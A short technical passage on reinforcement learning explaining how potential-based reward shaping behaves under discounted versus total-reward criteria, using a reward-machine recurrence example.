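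Whether shaping preserves a reward's meaning also depends on the criterion. For example, suppose the original reward is 0 everywhere and Φ is the reward, 0 or 1, that the environment-built machine for recurrence would give in the current state. Under discounting, the shaped reward still ranks all policies equally. Under total reward, with γ set to 1, shaping adds exactly the changes in the machine's reward described earlier, and every policy that maximises their sum also maximises the probability of recurrence.
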